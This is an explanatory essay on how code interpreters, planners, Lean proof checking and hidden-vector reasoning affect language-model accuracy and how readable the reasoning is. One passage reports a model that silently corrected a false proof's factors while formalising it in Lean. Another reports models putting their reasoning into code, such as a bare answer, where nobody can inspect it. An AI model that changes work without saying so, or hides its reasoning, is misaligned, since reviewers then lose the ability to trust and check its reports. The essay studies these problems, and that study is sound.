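Two groups published this idea in November 2022. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code. They put a few solved examples before each question to show Codex whether to reply with just an answer, written reasoning or a Python program. When Codex wrote a program, a Python interpreter ran it to compute the answer.

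| Task | Answer only | Written reasoning | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| The same problems with large numbers | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Working out dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Repeating words as instructed | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

Requiring Codex to write a program raised accuracy on all five tasks, often by a lot, compared with the unrestricted model, which is Codex answering directly. The last row covers only 32 questions, and Codex got 29 right with programs and 22 with written reasoning.

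In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) found similar gains with Codex on school mathematics and larger ones on questions about company accounts, which often involve figures in the millions. On one set of financial questions, Codex's accuracy rose from 40.4% with written reasoning to 64.5% with programs, even though the researchers accepted slightly inexact numbers from written reasoning. GPT-4, a stronger model, rose from 58.2% to 74.0% on the same questions. On a set of simple word problems, GPT-4 already scored 97.0% with written reasoning, and programs added only 0.4 percentage points.

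To make the large-number test, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. The accuracy of written reasoning fell by almost two thirds. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers examined, Codex wrote nearly the same reasoning for both versions of a question, which suggests that its method was still correct and the errors were in the arithmetic. Putting larger numbers in the solved examples barely helped.

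The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because about 96% of the reference answers came from the method's own programs. The researchers took programs that had answered the original questions correctly, inserted the new numbers and ran them again. A program that was right by luck would produce a wrong reference answer, and another program with the same flaw would be marked correct. They checked 25 programs by hand and found no such flaw. Some of the new questions also make no sense, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red.

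### Execution or notation?

When a model writes a program, an interpreter does the calculations, and the model has to express its solution in a stricter notation. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by having Codex write the program and then work out the result itself, without the interpreter. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, which was only slightly better than answering with no intermediate steps. They concluded that the main benefit came from combining the model with the interpreter.

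The 49-point fall overstates what the interpreter alone contributes, because the experiment removed the intermediate results as well as the interpreter. Codex had to answer immediately after the code, so a line such as `sent = 47 * 96` appeared without the value 4,512. Written reasoning normally records such values before using them.

Four years later, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a better test. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, they compared three methods: reasoning in prose, writing code and working through its execution in text, and running the same code in Python. They tested six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, three times each.

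| Problems | Prose | Code imitated by the model | Code run in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,113 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| 180 in basic arithmetic | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| 360 in hard optimisation, such as planning routes | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| 68 in scheduling, sorting and outlining sets of points | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Switching from prose to code changed overall accuracy by 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.5 points. This is strong evidence that nearly all of the gain on such tasks comes from execution.

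Because the imitated and executed answers come from the same programs, the researchers could also break the gain into two parts:

$$\underbrace{33.08\%}_{\text{only Python right}} - \underbrace{1.61\%}_{\text{only the model right}} = 31.47\%.$$

Python gave the right answer on 48.84% of all attempts. The models made a mistake on about two thirds of these working programs when they executed them themselves. When Python's answer was wrong, the models found the right one only about 3% of the time. That figure may overstate their ability to repair a program, because they might have ignored the faulty code and worked from the question.

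Some of the gain on hard optimisation may come from software that people had already written, because Python had access to scientific libraries, one of which solves optimisation problems. A program can call such a library in a single line, while a model that imitates the program has to do the library's work itself. The zeros in the last row are suspicious, because Python has a built-in command for sorting. The models may have misunderstood the inputs or the expected form of the answer, and running the code would not correct that.

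Tong and colleagues also argue that code loses nothing useful that prose contains. They prove this for a simple linear model in which both forms have the same essential content and prose adds variation in wording that is irrelevant to the answer. The proof depends largely on this assumption, which rules out prose containing anything useful that code omits.

Their experimental evidence is less conclusive. They had models translate their code into prose, then use that prose as reasoning. Across three models, the translated prose helped about as much as prose written directly, with no significant difference. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 52.0% with translated prose, 56.5% with prose written directly and 39.0% with no reasoning. Translated prose remained less accurate however many examples the translator received, so either the code left out useful information or the translation lost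 it.

The results for school mathematics are less clear than those for algorithmic tasks. Chen and colleagues report that using a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's written reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, while full programs reached 71.6%. They attribute the small gain to the calculator's rigid method of finding equations in the text, which probably missed many errors. Writing code may also have helped Codex organise its solutions, which would matter more in a word problem than in a task that already describes an algorithm.

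### Names that Python ignores

Readability affected accuracy in the 2022 experiments. Python runs a program the same way whether a variable is named `returned` or `c`, but when Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful names with single letters, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for written reasoning. Adding explanatory comments, which Python ignores, raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.6% to 60.2%, when they removed the meaningful names.

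The likely reason is that a language model reads its own program as it writes it. By the last line, `baked - sent + returned` follows naturally from the question, whereas `a - b + c` requires the model to keep track of what each letter means. Compressing the program into one expression lowered accuracy further, to 47.8% in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On these problems, the programs easiest for a person to follow were also the most accurate. Stronger models may depend less on readable code.

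### Steps that no interpreter can run

Many questions need judgement before calculation. To count the vegetables in a list, for instance, a model first has to decide which items are vegetables. In the PAL examples, the model makes this decision while writing the program, which contains only the vegetables and their quantities. A reader can see which items the model included, but the program doesn't contain a rule for choosing them.

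*Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, a 2023 method by Qing Lyu and colleagues, extends the approach to other formal languages. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the model translates the question into a language such as Python, Datalog (for facts and rules) or PDDL (for planning problems). Separate software then derives the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) divides the work the same way for logic puzzles, and guarantees faithful reasoning if the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the answer still follows from the formal text, but that text describes a different problem.

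*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the program include steps that can't run. In one example, a person has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and the question is how many fruits there are. The model writes a loop that calls a function named `is_fruit` for each object but never defines the function. Python runs the lines it can. When a call to `is_fruit` raises an error, the language model supplies the result, such as "true" for the orange and "false" for the violin. Python then resumes and adds up the fruit to get seven.

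On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks ranging from arithmetic to film recommendations, an OpenAI model from 2022 scored 84% with this method, 12 points higher than with written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 91% with it.

The higher accuracy comes with a weaker bottleneck. When the language model supplies a missing value, its input includes the original question and the program's history as well as the function call. The value could therefore depend partly on the answer the model already predicts, which would make the emulated step a side channel. A reader can still check whether "false" is right for a violin much more easily than they could check an unnamed vector, but people might disagree about the correct value for a function such as `is_sarcastic`.

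### Models trained to use code

Researchers have also trained models to write and run programs in the middle of their reasoning. The model reads each program's output before continuing, and may run several. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, claim to prove that tools such as code execution expand what a language model can do.

Their formal proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of $m$ bits to each input. A model with access to the oracle can ask for the string, and a model without access has to guess it. The probability $q$ that the text-only model produces a given correct solution is therefore

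$$q = p \times 2^{-m},$$

where $p$ is the probability for the model with the tool. For a string of 256 bits, $q$ is practically zero. But this has little bearing on arithmetic. The oracle's output is new information, like a fact in a database, and no amount of thought can replace it. A model could in principle work out $47 \times 96$ in text.

Lin and Xu's argument about length is more relevant. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, but a model would need at least ten million tokens to write out every check. Whatever the limit on response length, some calculations are too long to write out even though a program that performs them would fit.

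This shows that tools make more methods feasible, but not necessarily that they make more problems solvable, because a shorter method may exist. For example, a model could add every whole number up to ten million in one line of prose with the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Tools make more problems solvable only if no short method exists or the model can't find one.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with the same model reasoning in text. The last column shows the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

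| Problems | Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a competition for school students | Text only | 51.8% | 86.7% |
| | With Python | 68.4% | 96.7% |
| 512 difficult olympiad problems | Text only | 35.9% | 68.4% |
| | With Python | 51.3% | 82.0% |

When each model had 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the olympiad problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The model with Python was ahead by about nine points even on the problems that depended most on abstract insight rather than a standard algorithm, partly because it could test conjectures with small programs.

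The gap between these figures reflects training as well as the Python interpreter, because the text-only model in the table had no extra training on the 10,000 problems. Both models also had to finish within 16,384 tokens, which favours the more compact notation. The experiment is still good evidence that a model trained to use Python can solve more problems than it could before.

In this design, the model writes prose before and after each program and gives the final answer itself, so it can ignore a program's output or combine it with reasoning that never entered the code. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, the interpreter's output was usually the final answer.

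Another result from Lin and Xu bears more directly on whether readable steps lower accuracy. When they adjusted the training to encourage earlier use of code, the model's first program on AIME 2025 appeared after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of times it ran code rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. Accuracy stayed about the same even though programs did more of the work. The researchers found no sign that the model was inserting trivial code to earn the training reward.

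*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also finds that code lets a reasoning model solve a wider range of problems and shortens its reasoning. Geometry improved least among the four kinds of problem it examined. Chen and colleagues saw little difference between programs and prose on geometry in 2022, so this weakness has persisted despite large changes in models and training.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

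A model that calculates more reliably has less to gain from an interpreter on a given problem. If the chance of getting each calculation right rises from 97% to 99.9%, the chance of getting eight right rises from 78% to 99%. But over a thousand calculations, the better model would still make at least one mistake 63% of the time. The advantage of running a program should shrink on familiar tests but remain on problems that need many more calculations.

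The evidence broadly fits this expectation. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that language models already do well on problems like those in GSM8K without outside solvers. Solvers help weaker models, and they help with puzzles that require repeated trial and error, such as hard versions of puzzles in which clues reveal who lives in which house.

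Tong and colleagues ran a small test on two models much stronger than those in their main experiment. GPT-5.4 was right 42.6% of the time in prose, 41.4% when imitating code and 54.0% when Python ran the code. Running the code beat imitating it by about 13 points, compared with 31 for the older models. The 54.0% figure excludes 26 of the 350 executed programs. If all 26 counted as wrong, the figure would fall to 50.0% and the advantage to about nine points.

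Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% in prose, 73.4% with imitated code and 77.5% with executed code. These scores can't establish how much either code or execution contributed, because the prose score comes from 330 answers and the executed score from only 138, and the excluded problems may have been harder. If the scores were comparable, they would suggest that code helps this model mainly as a notation.

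Running programs therefore still gave an advantage in at least one strong model from early 2026, on tasks chosen to suit programs. The gap may be larger or smaller in the stronger models released since then. A model that can run code at any time will also show little difference between answering freely and answering through a program, because it may write the same program either way.

### When code does worse than prose

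Some models write code too poorly to benefit. In the 2022 experiments, an early OpenAI text model solved 26.5% of the GSM8K problems in prose and only 8.6% with programs. A later version of the same model solved 46.9% in prose and 65.8% with programs.

Even models that are good at programming have trouble with some tasks. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) tested six models and found that neither code nor prose was always best. For tasks such as planning how several robots should lift boxes, a program must check constraints, search for a good plan and simulate the result. In one example, a model's program entered an infinite loop, while its prose answer was at least partly correct.

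The paper also found that code weakened reasoning about dates, although Gao and colleagues had found an 11-point gain on the same kind of test. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the models differed and Gao and colleagues gave Codex solved examples written for the task. But they show that a task's subject alone doesn't determine whether a program will help.

Most failures with code occur when the model writes the program, before the interpreter runs it. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them the program used a wrong value, in 33% the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The other 5% were probably correct. In Tong and colleagues' main experiment, 70% of the failed programs ran normally and returned a wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice than a crash. The others contained invalid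 code, crashed or ran out of time.

A readable program does give a person a chance to catch such errors. The PAL paper opens with a bakery problem in which written reasoning subtracts six returned loaves instead of adding them. Someone who understands the problem could quickly spot the same mistake in `baked - sent - returned`. The experiments here didn't measure how often people would find errors like this in longer programs.

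A program can also hide reasoning that took place elsewhere. The *Steering* paper found that models forced to answer in code sometimes wrote textual reasoning in the form of a program. In an extreme case, the bakery program would contain only `answer = 2106`. The interpreter would run it and the answer would depend only on the program, but the language model would have done the calculation internally, where nobody can inspect it. This resembles the bird models that recognise the species first and then report its usual attributes.

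Chen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem, in which models without solved examples to follow tended to reason in comments instead of in the code. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers made the models slightly less likely to produce the symbol that begins a comment. Comments had helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those comments explained lines of working code instead of replacing them.

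### What a gain requires

Tong and colleagues' breakdown gives a general condition. If a program is correct with probability $b$, the model would execute a correct program wrongly with probability $e$, and it would find the right answer despite a faulty program with probability $r$, then running the program helps whenever

$$b\,e > (1-b)\,r.$$

In their main experiment, $b$ was 0.49, $e$ was 0.68 and $r$ was 0.03, so the condition held easily. It would fail for some other tasks, such as deciding whether a customer's email is sarcastic. A model might write a useful program for this 30% of the time, execute it wrongly 5% of the time and judge the email correctly without it 80% of the time. Running the program would then lower accuracy by about 54 percentage points.

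For programs to be more accurate than ordinary prose, running them must also remove more errors than translating the question into code introduces. This is most likely when the quantities in the question are clear, the solution needs many exact steps, and the model was trained on plenty of similar code. Letting the model choose between code and prose avoids some of the losses in accuracy, but only some of its answers will come with a program that a person can run.

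A person can check that a program computes its answer by changing one of its inputs and running it again. A program that only prints the answer has no input to change. If the bakery sends out 48 crates instead of 47, the answer should fall by 96, from 2,106 to 2,010.

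## Do symbolic plans and formal proofs help or hurt?

Planners and proof checkers use languages that are stricter than Python and give every object, rule and step an exact logical meaning. As in Logic-LM, a language model first translates the problem. A planner then solves it, while a proof checker only checks a proof that the model has written. A solution can't use anything that the language can't express or that the model left out of the translation.

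### A block-stacking problem

Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A *domain file* gives the rules for one kind of problem, and a *problem file* gives the objects, the starting position and the goal. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used a problem with five blocks in one tower. Block b1 is on the table, with b2, b4, b3 and b5 above it in that order. A robot arm that can hold one block must rearrange them so that b1 is on b2, b4 is on b1, and b3 is on b5. A correct problem file is short:

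```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (arm-empty) (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2)
       (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

The domain file defines four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The arm can unstack one block from another only if it is empty and nothing is on the upper block. Afterwards, the arm holds the upper block and the lower one is clear. The planner searches for a sequence of allowed actions that makes every line of the goal true, and here it found one with 12 actions.

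When asked for a plan directly, GPT-4 put b2 on b5 in the fourth step, although its second step had already put b3 there. Putting b2 on the table instead would have made the whole plan work. A planner can't make this mistake, because the rules forbid stacking a block on one that isn't clear.

In Liu and colleagues' method, GPT-4 writes only the problem file, a human expert supplies the domain file, and a planner finds the plan. They tested seven kinds of task, with 20 examples of each. In both columns below, GPT-4 first saw one solved example, and any valid plan counts as a success.

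| Task | GPT-4 plans | GPT-4 translates and a planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers with a climbing robot | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

On average, the planner raised the success rate from 17% to 69%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the planner, because an expert had written out the rules for it.

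Translation was the weak point. Without a solved example, GPT-4 failed to write a usable problem file for any of the 140 tasks. For the five blocks, it used the invented term `empty` instead of `arm-empty` and omitted that b1 was on the table. On the floor-tile tasks, it left tiles unconnected even with an example, so the planner found no solution. That kind of failure is easy to notice, but if GPT-4 had omitted `(on b4 b1)` from the goal, the planner could have returned a plan that was valid for that file but left b4 on the table.

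### Models that plan without a planner

Language models have since become much better at planning. As late as January 2025, Sel, Jia and Jin wrote in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that even GPT-4 struggled to match people at block stacking without extra support, though their own prompting method did better than people. Many such studies used PlanBench, whose block problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

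*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder tasks, including block problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The researchers generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds and gave the PDDL files directly to the language models. The models had no tools, and separate software checked every plan. The researchers also repeated the test with all the meaningful names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a planner.

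| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, a lead of only three percentage points that another set of tasks might reverse. Every model that had solved any tasks did worse with the random names, much as Codex wrote worse programs with single-letter variable names. Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so its training may have included similar ones. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with the random names.

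Planners are still useful. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 tasks in a domain called Rovers, where Gemini solved 16, although Gemini solved 44 of the 45 in Childsnack, where the planner solved 23. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, but a designer would have had to know in advance which one to choose. Corrêa and colleagues add that planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the *shortest* plan. The planners also run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

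The models received finished PDDL files, so this experiment didn't test translation from English into PDDL. If a model had to write the problem file from an English description and got it right 90% of the time, the best planner would solve about 59% of the tasks instead of 65%. A model that planned directly from the English might misread it too, so these results can't show which method would do better on problems described in English.

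These results show that a readable plan doesn't have to come from a planner. Gemini's answer is a list of actions in the same form as the planner's, and the same software can check it. Requiring a formal plan as the output therefore doesn't seem to hurt strong models much on these tasks. Requiring a planner to do the search helped GPT-4 a lot, but would now worsen results on some kinds of task and improve them on others.

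### What the Lean proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes such a proof as a series of *tactics*, which are commands that each change what remains to be proved. For example, the following proof shows that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
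  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line states the theorem. The second gives a factorisation, and the tactic `ring` confirms it by algebra. The third substitutes the factors into the claim. The last line combines the facts that a square is never negative and that $x + 1$ isn't negative when $x$ is at least −1. If the second line had the factors $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead, Lean would reject the proof.

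A small program called the kernel makes Lean's final decision on whether to accept a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement matches the original problem. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A careless translation can therefore turn the false claim that $a - b$ is never negative into a theorem that Lean accepts.

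Writing in Lean takes more work than writing in prose. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) reports that even obvious steps need explicit code, and that arguments from geometric intuition have no direct equivalent. It also reports that Lean was poorly suited to exploration, so each argument had to be worked out on paper first. However, the paper notes that published papers contain subtle mistakes because people leave out "obvious" steps.

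Models have similar trouble. According to *MathAdv* (2026), in many failed Lean proofs the model starts from a reasonable mathematical idea but then skips a necessary step, picks a tactic that can't prove the current claim, or cites a theorem that isn't in Lean's library. A person might accept the same idea in prose, so a test that counts only finished Lean proofs can underestimate how much mathematics a model can do.

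### Formal and informal proofs at the Olympiad

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a companion system for geometry together scored 28 of 42 points on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. That score is equivalent to a silver medal, but the comparison with students is rough. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

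A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limits and used no tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Members of its team told Scientific American that this was progress, because earlier models tended to make something up. Google DeepMind also scored 35 points that year with a system that worked in ordinary language.

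The results show that a model can reach gold level without writing formal proofs, but we can't tell from the two years by how many points the formal language lowered the score. The problems were different, and the later OpenAI model was a general reasoning system that used a lot of computation. OpenAI also organised its own test.

Lean may still have helped AlphaProof in training, because a checker can grade millions of attempts automatically. The mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that models working in prose could get enough feedback, since there aren't enough people to grade so many long proofs. OpenAI evidently found a way around this, but The Decoder notes that the company gave few details.

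### Finding a proof and knowing that it is right

Suppose a model writes prose proofs for 100 problems and 80 are right, but nobody knows which. The model then writes Lean proofs for 50 of those 80. A system that accepted only Lean proofs would solve 50 problems, 30 fewer than the unrestricted model. A system that gave all 100 answers and marked the 50 with Lean proofs would still solve 80. Readers could rely on the marked answers and would know to check the other 50, of which 30 are right. In this example, the loss of accuracy comes entirely from withholding unchecked answers.

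Checking can also raise accuracy when a model makes several attempts. If each prose attempt has a 10% chance of being right, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will include a correct proof 88% of the time, but someone still has to find it among the wrong ones. If writing in Lean halves the chance of success to 5%, 20 attempts will include a correct proof only 64% of the time, but Lean's checker will identify it. That 64% success rate is still much higher than the 10% for a single attempt in prose.

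Recent systems often search for an argument in prose and formalise it afterwards. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI is still adding more Lean proofs, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model succeeds at writing them.

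If OpenAI had released only results with Lean proofs, it would have held back more than half of the main results, probably including many correct ones. But the day after releasing the rest as well, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error, just as it rejects the wrong factorisation above.

In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Alex Townsend argues that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Experts have to check the others by hand, which is slow. OpenAI itself says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which is about an earlier set of ten research problems,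 that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives the company's figures as about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The checking therefore added about a fifth to the time and didn't restrict the original search. These figures come from a single success, so they leave out any results that the model found but couldn't formalise. They may also leave out human work, since OpenAI's researchers helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for the results in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

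### When the checked proof is not the one people read

A model that formalises its own written proof may change the argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the theorem about $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, based on the wrong factors $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was right. In another example, they gave the model a correct proof, and it substituted a different correct one.

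They found the same problem in the Navier–Stokes release. One step in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function by the derivatives of another function, $F$, from which it comes. The paper and the closest Lean result state, respectively,

$$\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m} \le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m} \le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The superscripts give the highest order of derivative that each side includes. The paper claims that four extra derivatives of $F$ are enough, but the Lean proof needs five, so its result is weaker. The two versions also use different calculations to reach their bounds. For a later pressure estimate, both the bound and the argument differ.

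Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians can trust the theorem, but they still have to check the paper's argument themselves. They need that argument to understand the result or use its methods elsewhere.

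A mathematical result can be correct and still be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof of the same result might settle whether the theorem is true without making the explanation any clearer.

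Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. People can still check a particular translation. *Unit* (2026) suggests making that easier by giving each named idea and each step of a detailed written proof its own counterpart in the formal proof, so that a person can compare them in pairs.

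*FaithSieve* (2026) recommends formalising small steps one at a time and checking that each Lean statement matches the sentence it came from. In the false polynomial proof, the step to formalise would be $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2$. Lean could not have accepted it, because at $x = 0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

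## Is written reasoning weaker than reasoning in hidden vectors?

Reasoning written in ordinary language gets no help from an interpreter or proof checker, yet it usually makes a language model more accurate than answering immediately, as it did for Codex on school mathematics. Answering immediately is therefore too weak a baseline to show how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by putting its steps into words. A better baseline is *hidden-vector reasoning*, which researchers usually call latent reasoning. Here the model also takes many steps before answering, but carries them out in its internal vectors without turning them into words.

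### Why writing helps

Almost all language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing vectors through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below finishes. A model with 32 layers that answers immediately is therefore limited to 32 sequential rounds of computation, however long the question is.

Suppose a question lists a series of swaps among five cups in a row and asks for their final order. Combining the swaps in pairs, and then combining the results in pairs, takes fewer rounds than following the swaps one by one, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, each step needs only the last order and the next swap, so the model can handle a longer list by writing more steps.

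Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision cannot solve problems like the cups without written steps once the list is long enough. With $T$ written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve, in effect by writing the output of one gate at a time. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining permutations and repeated squaring. A few layers were enough when the networks used written steps, but without them the networks needed many layers or failed completely.

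What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, but gains a clear new ability if the number grows in proportion to the length. For a question of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program by keeping the program's memory in the text, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

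The content of the written steps also matters. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers produced a row of meaningless dots before answering, and on some tasks this worked as well as written reasoning. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, which helps if the work can be done in parallel. But dots don't lift the limit on sequential work because, unlike ordinary written steps, they carry no results into the next step. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that written steps store intermediate values much as a program's variables do, based on two artificial tasks and a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

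The proofs show what some setting of the network's weights could do. They don't guarantee that training will find it.

### What choosing a word discards

The model's last layer outputs a vector $h_t$ of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model converts this vector into a probability for every token, chooses one token $x_{t+1}$, and looks up that token's fixed input vector $e(x_{t+1})$ to start the next step. If the model gives 55% probability to one route through a problem and 45% to another, and writes down the first, the input vector for the next step contains no record of the second.

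A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can store 65,536 bits. This comparison exaggerates how much information is lost when a model reasons in text, because later steps can still use the internal vectors from earlier ones. However, each layer can use only the earlier vectors produced by the layer below it. A result that first appears in layer 30 is therefore available to layer 31 at the next step, but it can reach layer 1 only through the chosen token.

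In *The Latent Space*, a survey of hidden-vector methods, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that many words in written reasoning serve grammar and flow, and that each requires a full pass through the network. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) also cite brain scans in which people's language areas stay largely inactive while they reason. These scans suggest that people can reason without words, but they are weak evidence about networks that learned mostly from text.

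### Coconut

The method that Hao and colleagues introduced is called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". It skips the choice of a word and feeds the vector straight back in:

$$\text{written: } \; \text{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } \; \text{input}_{t+1} = h_t.$$

After a set number of these hidden steps, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

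The model first learns from written solutions to write out every step. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two hidden vectors, then the second, and so on until no written reasoning is left. The hidden vectors are trained only to help the model predict the text that remains.

The researchers tested the method on the small model GPT-2, using school arithmetic and a logic task they created, ProsQA. A ProsQA question lists facts about invented creatures, such as "every lempus is a rorpus", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. To answer, the model has to find the chain of facts linking the individual to the correct category, among many facts that are not part of it.

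| How GPT-2 reasons | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Hidden vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, pause markers instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same gradual training, no hidden steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Hidden vectors without gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

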